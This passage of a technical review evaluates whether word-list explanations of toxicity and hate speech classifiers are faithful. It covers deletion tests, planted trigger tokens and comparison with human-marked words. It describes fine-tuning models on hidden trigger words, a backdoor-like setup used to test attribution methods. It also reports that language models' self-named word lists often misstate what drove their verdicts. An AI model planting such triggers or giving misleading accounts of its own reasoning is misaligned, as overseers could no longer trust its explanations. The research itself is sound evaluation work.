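DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings for comparison. For a film review classifier, LIME's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random ones, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. LIME had clearly found words that mattered to the classifier, though its 0.187 would mean little without the random score.

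The percentages were also designed for longer texts. The film reviews average 774 tokens, so the top 1% is about eight tokens, whereas 1% of a ten-word comment is a tenth of a word. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit for comparing attribution methods, drops any word that lowered the score, then tests the rest in steps of 10% up to 100%. If all ten words of a comment raised the score, it tests lists of one word, two words and so on up to ten. The three-word list that a moderator sees is only one of those ten, so it may have failed the test even if the average is good.

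Deleting a fixed number of words can mislead when posts are short. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) masked the top five tokens when testing hate speech classifiers for Hindi, Telugu and English, but their Telugu posts average only 6.5 words. Masking five tokens can remove most of such a post, after which almost any list would look comprehensive. For a list on a moderator's screen, deleting exactly the words shown and reporting the new score would be more informative.

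### When the measures disagree

Two reasonable measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats this as a practical problem for anyone who has to audit a system. The disagreement already appears in the ERASER results for film reviews, where gradient scores did better than attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 to 0.129, higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 to 0.097, lower is better).

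In a more extreme ferret example, a sentiment classifier gave the sarcastic review "Great movie for a great nap!" a 92% chance of being positive. Integrated gradients multiplied by the input gave every word a negative score, so ferret's filter left no words to delete and comprehensiveness was 0.00, compared with 0.41 for SHAP. But on a third measure, which compares an explanation's ranking with the leave-one-out ranking, the same integrated gradients scores did better than SHAP's, 0.52 to 0.43, so a researcher using only that measure would favor an explanation that had no words left after filtering.

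There are still reasons to use the two ERASER measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them, citing an earlier comparison in which they favoured more faithful explanations than four other measures did and took little computation. But they also favour methods that resemble the tests. LIME deletes words and fits the resulting scores, which is almost what a deletion test measures, and this partly explains its strong results in ERASER. The problem is greater for another check, described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which tests whether the attribution scores add up to the change in the classifier's output. Methods built to satisfy that requirement pass automatically.

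### Results for hate speech and misogyny

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are popular measures, but evidence from tests on classifiers of abusive language is limited. The hate speech example in ferret uses a BERT classifier and ten posts from HateXplain, a dataset of annotated hate speech. SHAP and plain gradients did best on both measures. Ten posts are enough to demonstrate the software, but too few to guide a site's choice of attribution method.

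Some of the same researchers looked at individual examples in more detail in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022). They trained BERT classifiers on 4,000 English and 5,000 Italian tweets, then compared plain gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion, which removes a word while varying the words around it. For each example, they also deleted one token at a time and recorded the change in the probability of misogyny. The attribution scores below are scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1 for each sentence.

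| Sentence | Deleted word | Change in probability | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a smart woman" | "woman" | −0.48 | 0.78 | −0.20 |
| "Ann is in the kitchen" | "Ann" | −0.40 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| "Ann is in the kitchen" | "kitchen" | −0.24 | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| "David is in the kitchen" | "David" | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.36 |

The classifier wrongly labelled the sentences about the smart woman and Ann as misogynous. In both, SHAP identified words whose removal greatly lowered the probability of that label, while integrated gradients gave those words the wrong sign. A word list from SHAP would have exposed the classifier's bias. In the last row, however, SHAP attributed much of the harmless verdict to "David", and deleting the name changed almost nothing.

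Attanasio and colleagues also tested an abusive tweet containing three vulgar words, which the classifier correctly scored at 0.90. Deleting the last of the three lowered the score by 0.13, while deleting either of the others changed it by less than 0.01. They concluded that explanations highlighting those other two were not faithful, but that doesn't follow. The score was still about 0.77 without the word that mattered most, so something else in the tweet was keeping it high. That may well have been the other two vulgar words, as with "idiot" and "moron". Deleting all three words together would have shown whether it was.

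An Italian example shows the reverse pattern. The text opens with a vulgar two-word interjection that the classifier had learned to associate with non-misogynous text, and its predicted probability of misogyny was 0.03. Removing either word raised that probability by at least 0.80. The effect needed both words, but SHAP assigned −0.69 to one and −0.01 to the other. Attanasio and colleagues counted this explanation as faithful, although on a strict reading it failed for one of the two words.

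They recommended SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion and advised against gradients and attention. Their evidence was a few chosen sentences, with no averages over the test sets, and they judged plausibility by their own expectations. Their follow-up check is more convincing. The explanations showed the classifier relying on one vulgar word, so they checked every test tweet that contained it and found a false-positive rate of 0.93, compared with 0.49 overall.

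### Men, women and a misleading gap

If lists were less faithful for comments about one group, moderators would be worse informed about the comments where bias is most likely. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) looked for such a gap between texts about men and texts about women. They applied six attribution methods to five language models and compared the scores for the two genders on seven measures. The tasks were identifying the gender in a sentence, recognising stereotypes, and predicting reoffending from a line of text about a defendant. They did not test toxicity classifiers.

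Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between genders. In 54.8%, the difference also reached the usual cut-off for a small effect. These totals include measures of how simple and how stable the explanations were. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency alone, differences were significant in 71.5% of runs on stereotypes and 63% on reoffending. Which gender scored better depended more on the model than on the attribution method.

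However, two word lists can differ in comprehensiveness even when they are equally faithful. Suppose a classifier gives the correct gender a probability of 100% for both "He is cynically false about his childhood" and "She is cynically false about her childhood", and each list contains exactly the two gendered words in its sentence. Deleting those words leaves the same text in both cases, with no gendered words. If the classifier gives that text a 70% chance of being about a man, comprehensiveness is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the male sentence and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the female one. The scores would match only if the classifier gave the leftover text a 50% chance of being about a man.

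Dhaini and colleagues tried to rule out bias in the models by training BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs. More than 80% of runs still showed a significant gap, which they take as evidence that the attribution methods contribute to it. But balanced training does not ensure that a model is undecided about a sentence with its pronouns missing, because the training data contained no such sentences.

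The same issue affects toxicity scores. If a classifier overreacts to "Muslims", a comment containing that word will keep a fairly high score after someone deletes the insult, and a list naming only the insult will have low comprehensiveness. The low result is correct because the list left out a word that affected the score. But average comprehensiveness for comments about different groups will also vary with how the classifier scores the remaining text, even when every list is right.

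### Comments with holes in them

The main objection to deletion tests is that the score may change only because the remaining text is unlike the training data. Balkır and colleagues raise this objection to leave-one-out scores. Without "idiot", "fat" and "stop", the Wikipedia comment becomes "You are a big, spamming my userspace". The sufficiency test keeps only the listed words, so the classifier scores "fat idiot stop". Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that the measures in ferret have this limitation.

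Comparing the effect of deleting the listed words with that of deleting random words helps somewhat, because random deletions also damage the sentence. But the damage is different, because random deletions often remove words like "a" or "my", while an attribution method picks nouns and verbs.

The objection matters less to a writer revising a comment, because the test is close to what the writer will do, apart from repairing the grammar. It matters more to someone asking why the classifier flagged the original comment, because a broken sentence is poor evidence of that.

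Soft masking is an alternative to deleting whole words. It blanks out part of each word's embedding, in proportion to the word's attribution score. Dhaini and colleagues used both soft and ordinary measures, citing earlier work in which the soft ones were more accurate. On the stereotype task, they found significant gender gaps in under 20% of runs with the soft measures, compared with 71.5% with the ordinary ones. This difference doesn't show which measures are right. A partly erased embedding doesn't correspond to any real word, so it too is unlike the training data. Soft masking also uses the scores of all the words, so it evaluates the full ranking rather than whether the three words shown to a moderator were the right ones.

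Another reply is to retrain. In a method called ROAR, which DeYoung and colleagues contrast with their own, researchers remove the top-ranked features from the data, train a new model on what remains and measure how much worse it performs. Texts with gaps are normal for the new model, but it is not the model that flagged the comment. Without "idiot", the new model can learn to rely on "moron", which shows that the data contained a substitute but reveals little about what the original classifier used. The gaps themselves might also reveal the label, if the attribution method tends to leave them in certain places in toxic comments. Retraining takes a lot of computation because each method and each share of deleted words needs its own model, so six methods at five deletion levels would require 30 models. Outsiders cannot retrain a closed service such as Perspective. ROAR also evaluates an attribution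 method across a whole dataset and cannot show whether any single list is accurate.

A site that trains its own classifier could avoid some of this by masking random words during training. The classifier would then have seen masked comments before the test, and the model tested would be the one in use. This doesn't help with classifiers already deployed, and training with masks may change how the classifier decides or how well it performs. Random masks also differ from the targeted ones in a deletion test, so the classifier would still rarely have seen a comment with every insult removed.

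None of these replies helps with the two insults, because "you, you moron" is already a perfectly natural comment.

### Lists that a language model names itself

When a language model flags content, a site can prompt it to list the words that mattered. This takes one more response, needs no access to the model's internals, and produces a list that looks just like one from LIME or SHAP.

Attribution scores come from measurements of the classifier, whereas a language model generates its word list after its verdict, as a continuation of text that includes both the comment and that verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model has no access to the process that produced the verdict. A model trained on enough text can name "idiot" as the offensive word in a comment regardless of what led to the flag, and it could produce the same list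 to explain another classifier's decision. The paper also points out that asking for an explanation can change the verdict, so the explained decision may differ from the one the site would otherwise have received.

Deleting the words a model names is one way to test whether they affected its answer. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) did this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, though not for toxicity. They asked two versions of Tulu 2, a model built on the now old Llama 2, to classify the sentiment of tweets, the logical relations between sentences, and the topics of news texts, and to name the single most important word each time. They then replaced that word with "[REDACTED]" and asked for a new classification in a separate session. The answer changed in only 12% to 25% of cases, depending on the task and the version.

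That result is less bad than it sounds, because often no single word would change the answer. Doi and colleagues also tried redacting each word in turn and picked the one with the largest effect. On 1,000 tweets, redacting that word changed the smaller model's answer 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the word the model had named. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 13%. Redacting the words the models named therefore changed the answer between a third and half as often as redacting the most effective word.

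Doi and colleagues narrowed the difference by fine-tuning the models to name the word with the largest measured effect. On tweets, the smaller model named that word 30% of the time after training, up from 12%, but the rate fell in one of the six combinations of model and task. Training on correct classifications alone mostly didn't help, so the improvement came from the explanations. In effect, the fine-tuned model is an amortised explainer, meaning that it predicts which word has the largest leave-one-out score without deleting each word in turn.

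In *HateXScore*, Hu and Lee (2026) ran a deletion test for hate speech on seven language models and six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. They asked each model for a verdict and an explanation, masked every phrase that the explanation quoted from the post, and measured how much the probability of "hateful" changed. GPT-4o did best on explicit hate speech. Mistral 7B and the smallest Gemma model often quoted irrelevant phrases, even though their verdicts were about as accurate as those of other models.

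The measure can reward quotations that don't support the verdict. For a hateful verdict, it scores the size of the change but ignores its direction, so a phrase whose removal makes the post look *more* hateful also earns credit. For a harmless verdict, the score is 1 minus the change. Masking almost any phrase in a harmless post leaves it harmless, so irrelevant quotations can get nearly full marks. To validate their suite, Hu and Lee had three annotators assess 600 explanations by GPT-4o, including whether the quoted text influenced the verdict. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, such judgments measure plausibility.

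Rehman and colleagues could not compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral because, as prompted, these models gave verdicts without probabilities. Counting how many verdicts change, as Doi and colleagues did, is a cruder substitute.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that deletion tests work on language models at all. The same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs, and removing a comma can be enough to change one. Researchers therefore need to compare the rate of changed verdicts with the rate when they delete nothing. Language models also fill in missing words, and have continued to predict a sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed it. Replacing "idiot" in "You are a big fat idiot" with "[REDACTED]" still leaves an obvious insult, and the marker itself suggests that someone censored a rude word. If the verdict stays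 the same, "idiot" looks unimportant, even though the model may have guessed it from the gap.

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, test explanations without deleting words. They argue that much toxicity doesn't reside in particular words, so removing words is a poor test of an explanation written in sentences. Their method checks whether a model's later answers are consistent with the reasons it first gave. They asked three Llama models and Ministral 8B whether texts from five datasets were toxic and why, then showed each model its reasons and asked whether they were enough to justify the verdict. For a toxic verdict, they also asked about each reason separately, on the principle that a single toxic element makes a text toxic.

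Llama 70B's answers rated its full set of reasons as sufficient in over 90% of cases. Llama 8B's answers often did the same but then added more reasons. On the questions about single reasons, which Mothilal and colleagues scored from 0 to 1, Llama 8B averaged 0.36, while Llama 70B scored between 0.06 and 0.14, depending on the dataset. The two other models scored below 0.05, often because their answers repeated that the text was toxic instead of addressing the question.

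Those low scores show that the models answer questions about their own reasons badly, but are weaker evidence about faithfulness. A model's answers can consistently support a false reason. And if a model flagged "your kind" because of both words together, the correct answer is that neither word was enough alone, but this scoring would penalize that answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers the best evidence in favour of self-explanations. In its experiments, some models predicted another model's behaviour with and without that model's explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the errors. These gains are compatible with the poor results for single words, because an explanation in sentences can describe a general rule, such as treating any insult aimed at another user as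 toxic. The rule may help predict other verdicts even when the model cannot identify the word that decided a particular one.

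## Tests with planted cue words

Two attribution methods can produce different word lists for the same decision, and a site normally shows only one of them. *PLEX* (2025) compares a new method with LIME on a classifier that detects emotions in text. The two methods chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top-two lists overlapped by 55% and their top-three lists by about 50%.

Agreement across whole rankings can be even lower. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) measures it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was about 0.45 between attention weights and gradient times input, but near zero or negative between LIME and the other methods. This is partly because LIME scored whole words, while the other methods often scored fragments of words.

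Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do. But when their word lists conflict, a user can't tell from them whether the classifier relied on a particular word.

### SHAP and integrated gradients on news comments

Toxicity classifiers have the same problem. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from 50 news sites. They tested it on another 4,000. It was right 94% of the time, only slightly better than the 92% it would have scored by calling every comment harmless. The classifier caught 196 toxic comments, missed 120 and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

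Dhara and Sheth then explained some of the classifier's decisions with SHAP and integrated gradients. SHAP concentrated the attribution on a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread it more widely. Many of the wrongly flagged comments were political or emotional but not abusive, such as a sarcastic one about how "Lady" Hillary enjoys looking down on the "deplorable masses". Most of the attribution in these cases fell on isolated words, and Dhara and Sheth concluded that the classifier relied too heavily on single trigger words. The toxic comments it missed tended to be indirect or rhetorical, with weak attributions spread over many words.

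The worked examples don't support much of a comparison between the two methods, because each was applied to different comments. The SHAP examples are an abusive comment and the sarcastic one. The integrated gradients example is a harmless comment that the classifier labeled with 99.7% confidence, and its top three tokens were "away", "war" and "to". A harmless comment contains no insult that could receive most of the weight, so the difference between the word lists may come from the comments and not the methods. Even if both methods were applied to the same comment, we couldn't tell which list was right, because nobody knows what the classifier used.

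### Planting a known answer

Bastings and colleagues get around this by planting cues in the training data, so they already know what the model bases its predictions on. They take an ordinary dataset, such as the Wikipedia toxicity comments, and invent tokens that appear nowhere in it. They then copy some of the comments, insert the tokens at random positions and label each copy by a rule that depends only on the tokens. "Thanks for fixing the link" might become "Thanks for #1 fixing the link", with the label "toxic". The copies make the dataset 20% larger, so the model has to learn ordinary toxicity from most of the comments and the planted cue from the rest.

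There are three kinds of cue:

- **Single token.** The token #0 means harmless and #1 means toxic. The nearest real equivalent is an identity word that raises the score wherever it appears.
- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present, much as "your" and "kind" raise the score only together.
- **Ordered pair.** Both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first sets the label.

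For the two-token cues, Bastings and colleagues also insert single cue tokens into some ordinary comments without changing the labels, so that one token alone does not predict the label.

Next they check that the model has learned the rule by testing it on comments that all contain a cue and whose labels depend only on it. Across three datasets and all three cues, the BERT models scored at least 99.7%, and the LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text in sequence, at least 99.8%. Models of the same design trained without the cues scored 50%, no better than guessing. Nothing else in the comments indicates the label, so the first set of models must be using the planted tokens. They also still worked normally on unmodified toxicity comments, where planting lowered BERT's accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points and the LSTM's by no measurable amount.

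The accuracy check is weaker for the token in context. Every test comment contains the context token and either #0 or #1, so a model that looked only for #0 or #1 would also score 100%. The scattered single tokens should discourage this during training, but a score of 100% doesn't rule it out.

Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the tests with cues that always contradicted the comment's original label. This addresses another possible objection, that an attribution method might reasonably rank a token meaning "harmless" low in a comment that was harmless anyway, because the token is redundant there.

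### Which methods find the cue

The last step is to run each attribution method and see where the cue lands in its ranking. Precision is the share of the top places that cue tokens occupy, counting one place for the single token and two for the other cues. These are the results for the toxicity data:

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
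|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, best setting for each model | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| LIME, 100 copies | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The gradient norm, the length of each token's gradient, was almost perfect on BERT and poor on the LSTM. Integrated gradients did the reverse. A developer who tested integrated gradients on an LSTM could reasonably have trusted it, then got bad word lists after switching to BERT. Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that BERT's residual connections, which let information skip past layers, make its gradients less noisy. No method did well on both models with all three cues.

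Success with an easy cue didn't guarantee success with a harder one. On BERT, LIME with 3,000 copies ranked the single token first almost every time, but its precision for the two-token cue, a token in context, was only 0.59. A precision near 0.5 for a two-token cue often means that the method found one token and missed the other. To find both, a reader would have had to go down to 77th place on average in LIME's ranking, compared with second place in the gradient norm's. In a real comment containing "your kind", a similar error would be to list "kind" without "your".

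Precision is sometimes too harsh a measure for short lists. On the LSTM, the gradient norm ranked the single planted token first in 37% of comments, but the token's average rank was 2, so a three-word list would usually have included it. For the two-token cues, the list needed an average of 26 and 13 tokens to include both, so a three-word list would often have been incomplete. All these methods still beat random rankings, which had a precision of 0.03 to 0.07 on the LSTM.

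Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines a BERT model's label. The norm has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the toxicity score. The test doesn't penalise this, but a site that used the norm for word lists would have to delete each listed word in turn to find out.

### Settings and sample sizes

The same method can perform very differently depending on how it is set up. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision for the single token from 0.99 to about 0.4, presumably because positive and negative components cancel. For integrated gradients, the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text gave the best results on the LSTM, but on BERT it reached only 0.41 for the single token, against 0.69 for a baseline of mask tokens.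 Explaining BERT's final probability instead of the raw output behind it reduced that 0.69 to 0.27. Using ten times as many steps made almost no difference.

LIME's results also depended on how it removed words. On BERT, it found more of the ordered pair when it replaced removed words with an "unknown word" marker than when it deleted them (0.78 versus 0.58). On the LSTM, deletion worked better for the token in context (0.96 versus 0.85).

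Using fewer altered copies saves time but can reduce accuracy. With the marker on BERT, LIME ranked the single token first in 67% of comments using 100 copies and in 98% using 1,000, so increasing the number to 3,000 gained very little. A site that cut LIME to 100 copies would miss a third of the easiest cues. For the token in context, 3,000 copies improved precision only from 0.54 to 0.59, so most of those misses must have some cause other than too few copies.

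These figures all come from one trained model and one run per setting, so small differences mean little. BERT and LSTMs are also old designs, and the texts are all in English. A more basic limit is that planted tokens are easier to find than most real cues, because a planted token determines the label by itself, while a word like "idiot" usually affects it together with other words in the comment. A method that finds planted tokens could therefore still fail on ordinary comments, although missing them is a good reason to doubt a method.

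### Language models and more natural cues

Later tests have used language models. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, then measured what share of the attribution each method gave to that word. They made two versions of the model. On the version that responded to the trigger more reliably, leave-one-out gave the trigger word 100%, sampled Shapley values 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and integrated gradients 4%. The methods ranked in the same order on the other version, but none gave the trigger word more than 8%.

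The perfect score for leave-one-out is less impressive than it looks, because the method is ideally suited to prompts where deleting only one word changes the response. It would fail if a prompt had two triggers that each worked alone, as it does with the two insults, because deleting either one would leave the other in place. The shares also don't show how each method ranked the words. LIME gave the trigger only 37% of the credit but may still have ranked it first in many prompts.

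Integrated gradients came last here, yet it made no errors on small networks that Lee and colleagues built by hand to compute logical "and" and "or" from tables of numbers. They suggest that the method works poorly on text because there is nothing halfway between two words, so its path from the baseline to the prompt runs through meaningless inputs. On another hand-built network, the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library for attribution, gave high scores to inputs that had no effect on the prediction. The error disappeared when Lee and colleagues followed the method's original design. Two sites using the same method could therefore get different lists if their software implements it differently.

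Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue than #1. They inserted actors' names into film reviews, one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the sentiment. When just 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier got 84% of positive reviews right with the original actor's name, but only 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced it. At 1%, it got every review with a contradictory name wrong. If toxicity classifiers learn such cues as easily, a name planted in fewer than 500 of the roughly 160,000 Wikipedia comments could be enough to make one react to that name.

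Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores could distinguish the planted name from random names in the same positions. LIME did this better than integrated gradients. Their own method, which traces the label information that parts of the attention mechanism pass on, matched LIME on one measure and separated the planted name from the random names more widely on another. It needs one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000. But the test covers only names, and they warn that their method could mark a full stop as important if the model had gathered information from the whole sentence there.

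A test with only one attribution method is harder to interpret. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, planted label tokens in 80% of the training examples for two compact models similar to BERT and tracked the share of attribution they received during training. The share peaked around the third pass through the data, while accuracy on clean text stayed high. Dhayalkar measured the share with gradient times input, ignoring signs. In the tests by Bastings and colleagues, the signed version of that method ranked the single planted token first in only 29% of film-review sentences on BERT, so changes in the share might come from the method as well as the model.

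### Cues already in the data

Real classifiers pick up cues that nobody planted, but a classifier may not use every word that predicts the label in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026) gives the example of "never", which is strongly associated with contradiction in a large dataset of sentence pairs. The paper proposes using a language model to suggest possible shortcuts, then making minimal edits to the text to see whether the classifier's output changes. BERT relied on some cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not use.

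Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, come closest to doing this for word lists in moderation. They took comments that mention a race, gender or religion, replaced the identity word with another and recorded how much the classifier's probability changed. They then checked whether the identity word's attribution score was higher in comments where the swap changed the probability more. Leave-one-out did best on BERT, and gradient-norm methods on the language model Qwen3-4B. Averaging the gradient's components again worked badly.

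Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on comments that mention race into two halves by the gradient norm of the identity word. Swapping that word changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with higher norms and 0.09 in the other. Asking a language model to pick the five most important words was less informative. When Qwen3-4B's own list included the identity word, the average change was 3.55 points, and when it didn't, the change was still 1.49. Lists from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B were no better, with average changes of 3.33 points when they included the word and 1.65 when they didn't.

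Leave-one-out has an advantage in this test because deleting an identity word is much like swapping it. The scores were more useful for examining one classifier than for comparing several. They could not reliably identify the fairest model, and measuring the effect of swaps on a validation set worked better. Wang and colleagues also found that a method's faithfulness did not determine how well it detected biased predictions. A site that wants its word lists to show when a classifier is reacting to "Muslim" should therefore test whether they do so on the classifier it uses.

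## Comparison with words that people mark

Ordinary comments contain no planted cue, but people can mark the words they object to. Researchers call these words a human rationale, and many judge a word list by how much it overlaps with the rationale. Given Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to such comparisons, overlap can measure only plausibility, but papers often report it in the same table as comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

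### Scoring the overlap

Let $\hat{R}$ be the listed words and $R$ the marked words. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|\hat{R}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{token F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either.

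Suppose the list for the Wikipedia comment is "idiot", "fat" and "stop", and an annotator marked "big fat idiot". Precision and recall are both 2/3, so token F1 is 0.67, and IoU is 2/4, or 0.50. If the annotator had marked only "idiot", token F1 would be 0.50 and IoU would be 0.33.

Papers often also report an "IoU F1", which counts a listed stretch of text as a match if its IoU with a marked stretch is above 0.5. Here "fat idiot" would count as a full match, and "stop" would not count at all. Lists of scattered words score poorly on this measure. In one of the tests below, the same lists got a token F1 of 0.50 and an IoU F1 of 0.13.

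### HateXplain

The usual dataset for this comparison comes from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, by searching for words in existing lexicons. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. This gave 5,935 hateful posts, 5,480 offensive ones and 7,814 normal ones. For the other 919, all three crowdworkers chose different labels.

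If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three annotators, not always those who had chosen the label, highlighted the words that could justify it. On average, they marked between five and six tokens per post, and posts averaged 23 tokens. Many of the marked words were blunt. Three words ("retarded", "bitch" and "white") appeared in 47% of the offensive posts, partly because posts were found by keyword.

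Mathew and colleagues trained some classifiers on the labels alone and others on the labels and the marked words, then took each classifier's top five tokens as its list. The most accurate classifier did not produce the lists that best matched the marked words. BERT trained with the marked words was right 69.8% of the time, and lists based on its attention weights had a token F1 of 0.411. An older recurrent network trained with the same marks was right 62.9% of the time, but its lists had a token F1 of 0.506.

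Strangely, BERT's attention matched the marked words better (0.497) when it was trained without the marks. This may be partly because Mathew and colleagues chose their training settings for accuracy and not for the quality of the explanations.

### How well annotators agree

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.49 for the words marked in HateXplain. They report slightly lower agreement on the labels, at 0.42, and Mathew and colleagues report 0.46. The average IoU between annotators is 0.35, equivalent to a token F1 of about 0.52. In HateBRXplain, where two experts marked 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, agreement is higher, with an alpha of 0.62 and an average IoU of 0.67.

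One post in HateXplain attacks people who support illegal immigration and Islamic refugees, calling them idiots, progressives and globalists. All three annotators marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". Only one marked "idiot", and that annotator labelled the post offensive, while the other two labelled it hateful. Researchers usually keep the words that at least half of the annotators marked, which removes "idiot", the plainest insult in the post. A classifier whose list matched the six remaining words would get a perfect score, and one of the classifiers that Muscato and colleagues trained did.

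Muscato and colleagues tested the effect of keeping annotators' disagreement. They trained BERT classifiers on the words that most annotators marked, on every word that anyone marked, and on "soft" rationales that weight each word by how many annotators chose it. They conclude that softer versions generally do better, but the results are uneven. On HateXplain, one training method had a token F1 of 0.651 with the majority's words and either 0.681 or 0.474 with soft rationales, depending on the formula that penalised mismatches. On the Portuguese data, the majority's words did best. They used a fixed random seed, so small differences are weak evidence.

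They also asked five people to rate lists for forty HateXplain posts. In one post, the writer said that girls had better be joining the Boy Scouts "so they can bring them sandwiches like real women". The list for this post included "bring", "real" and "women" but not "sandwiches". Two raters gave its plausibility 4 out of 5, and the others gave it 3, 2 and 1. The raters also scored faithfulness, although they could not see what the classifier had used.

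All this limits what a high score can mean. A token F1 of 0.65 against the words marked by the majority is already higher than the typical overlap between two annotators, although matching the majority is easier because voting filters out individual quirks. Some of the labels are also questionable. Two researchers checked 597 test posts on which one classifier disagreed with HateXplain's labels, and judged the label doubtful in 335 of them.

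### Training attention to match people

The classifier in that check came from Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), trains BERT to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{attention}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second is the average squared difference between the attention each token receives and the annotators' marks (1 for a marked token, 0 for the rest). It applies only to hateful and offensive posts with marks. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts, and the main results use $\lambda = 10$. The tokens that receive the most attention serve as the explanation.

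These are results for BERT on HateXplain, with every list based on attention:

| Training | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Subgroup AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 | 0.762 |
| Labels and marks, method of Mathew and colleagues | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.807 |
| Labels and marks, SRA | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 | 0.714 |

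The last column measures bias by how often the classifier scores a toxic post that mentions a group above a harmless post that mentions the same group. Guessing would give 0.5. The column averages this rate over ten groups, with extra weight for the groups with the worst results.

Between the second row and the third, token F1 rises from 0.411 to 0.651, so the lists become much more like human ones. Comprehensiveness barely changes, and sufficiency improves. Both classifiers were trained on the marked words, so this compares two ways of using human rationales and does not show the effect of having them. The negative sufficiency means that the classifier scored the listed words alone slightly higher than the whole post. This is an improvement on the measure, but a list of a post's most hateful words would be expected to produce it whether or not the classifier had relied on those words in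 context.

A cleaner comparison is between SRA with the attention term switched off and SRA with $\lambda$ at 100. Token F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.678. Accuracy went from 0.684 to 0.700, and subgroup AUC from 0.7165 to 0.7157. Training on the marks transformed the explanations and left this measure of bias where it was. (SRA's low AUC in the table therefore isn't the fault of the marks, since it was equally low without them.)

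BERT has 144 attention heads, each with its own weights, and SRA trains just one of them to match the words people mark, so the classifier's decision can still depend on the other 143. Eilertsen and colleagues found that the choice of head hardly mattered, since each of the twelve heads in one layer reached a token F1 of about 0.65 when they trained it. They take this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that almost any head can learn to highlight the right words, which makes the highlighting weak evidence about how the classifier decides.

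The Portuguese results show the same pattern. SRA's lists matched the words people marked more closely, with a token F1 of 0.745, against 0.683 for SHAP on a classifier with the same base model. But SRA did much worse on comprehensiveness, a test of faithfulness, scoring 0.454 against SHAP's 0.846. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two classifiers were trained differently and the lists may differ in length.

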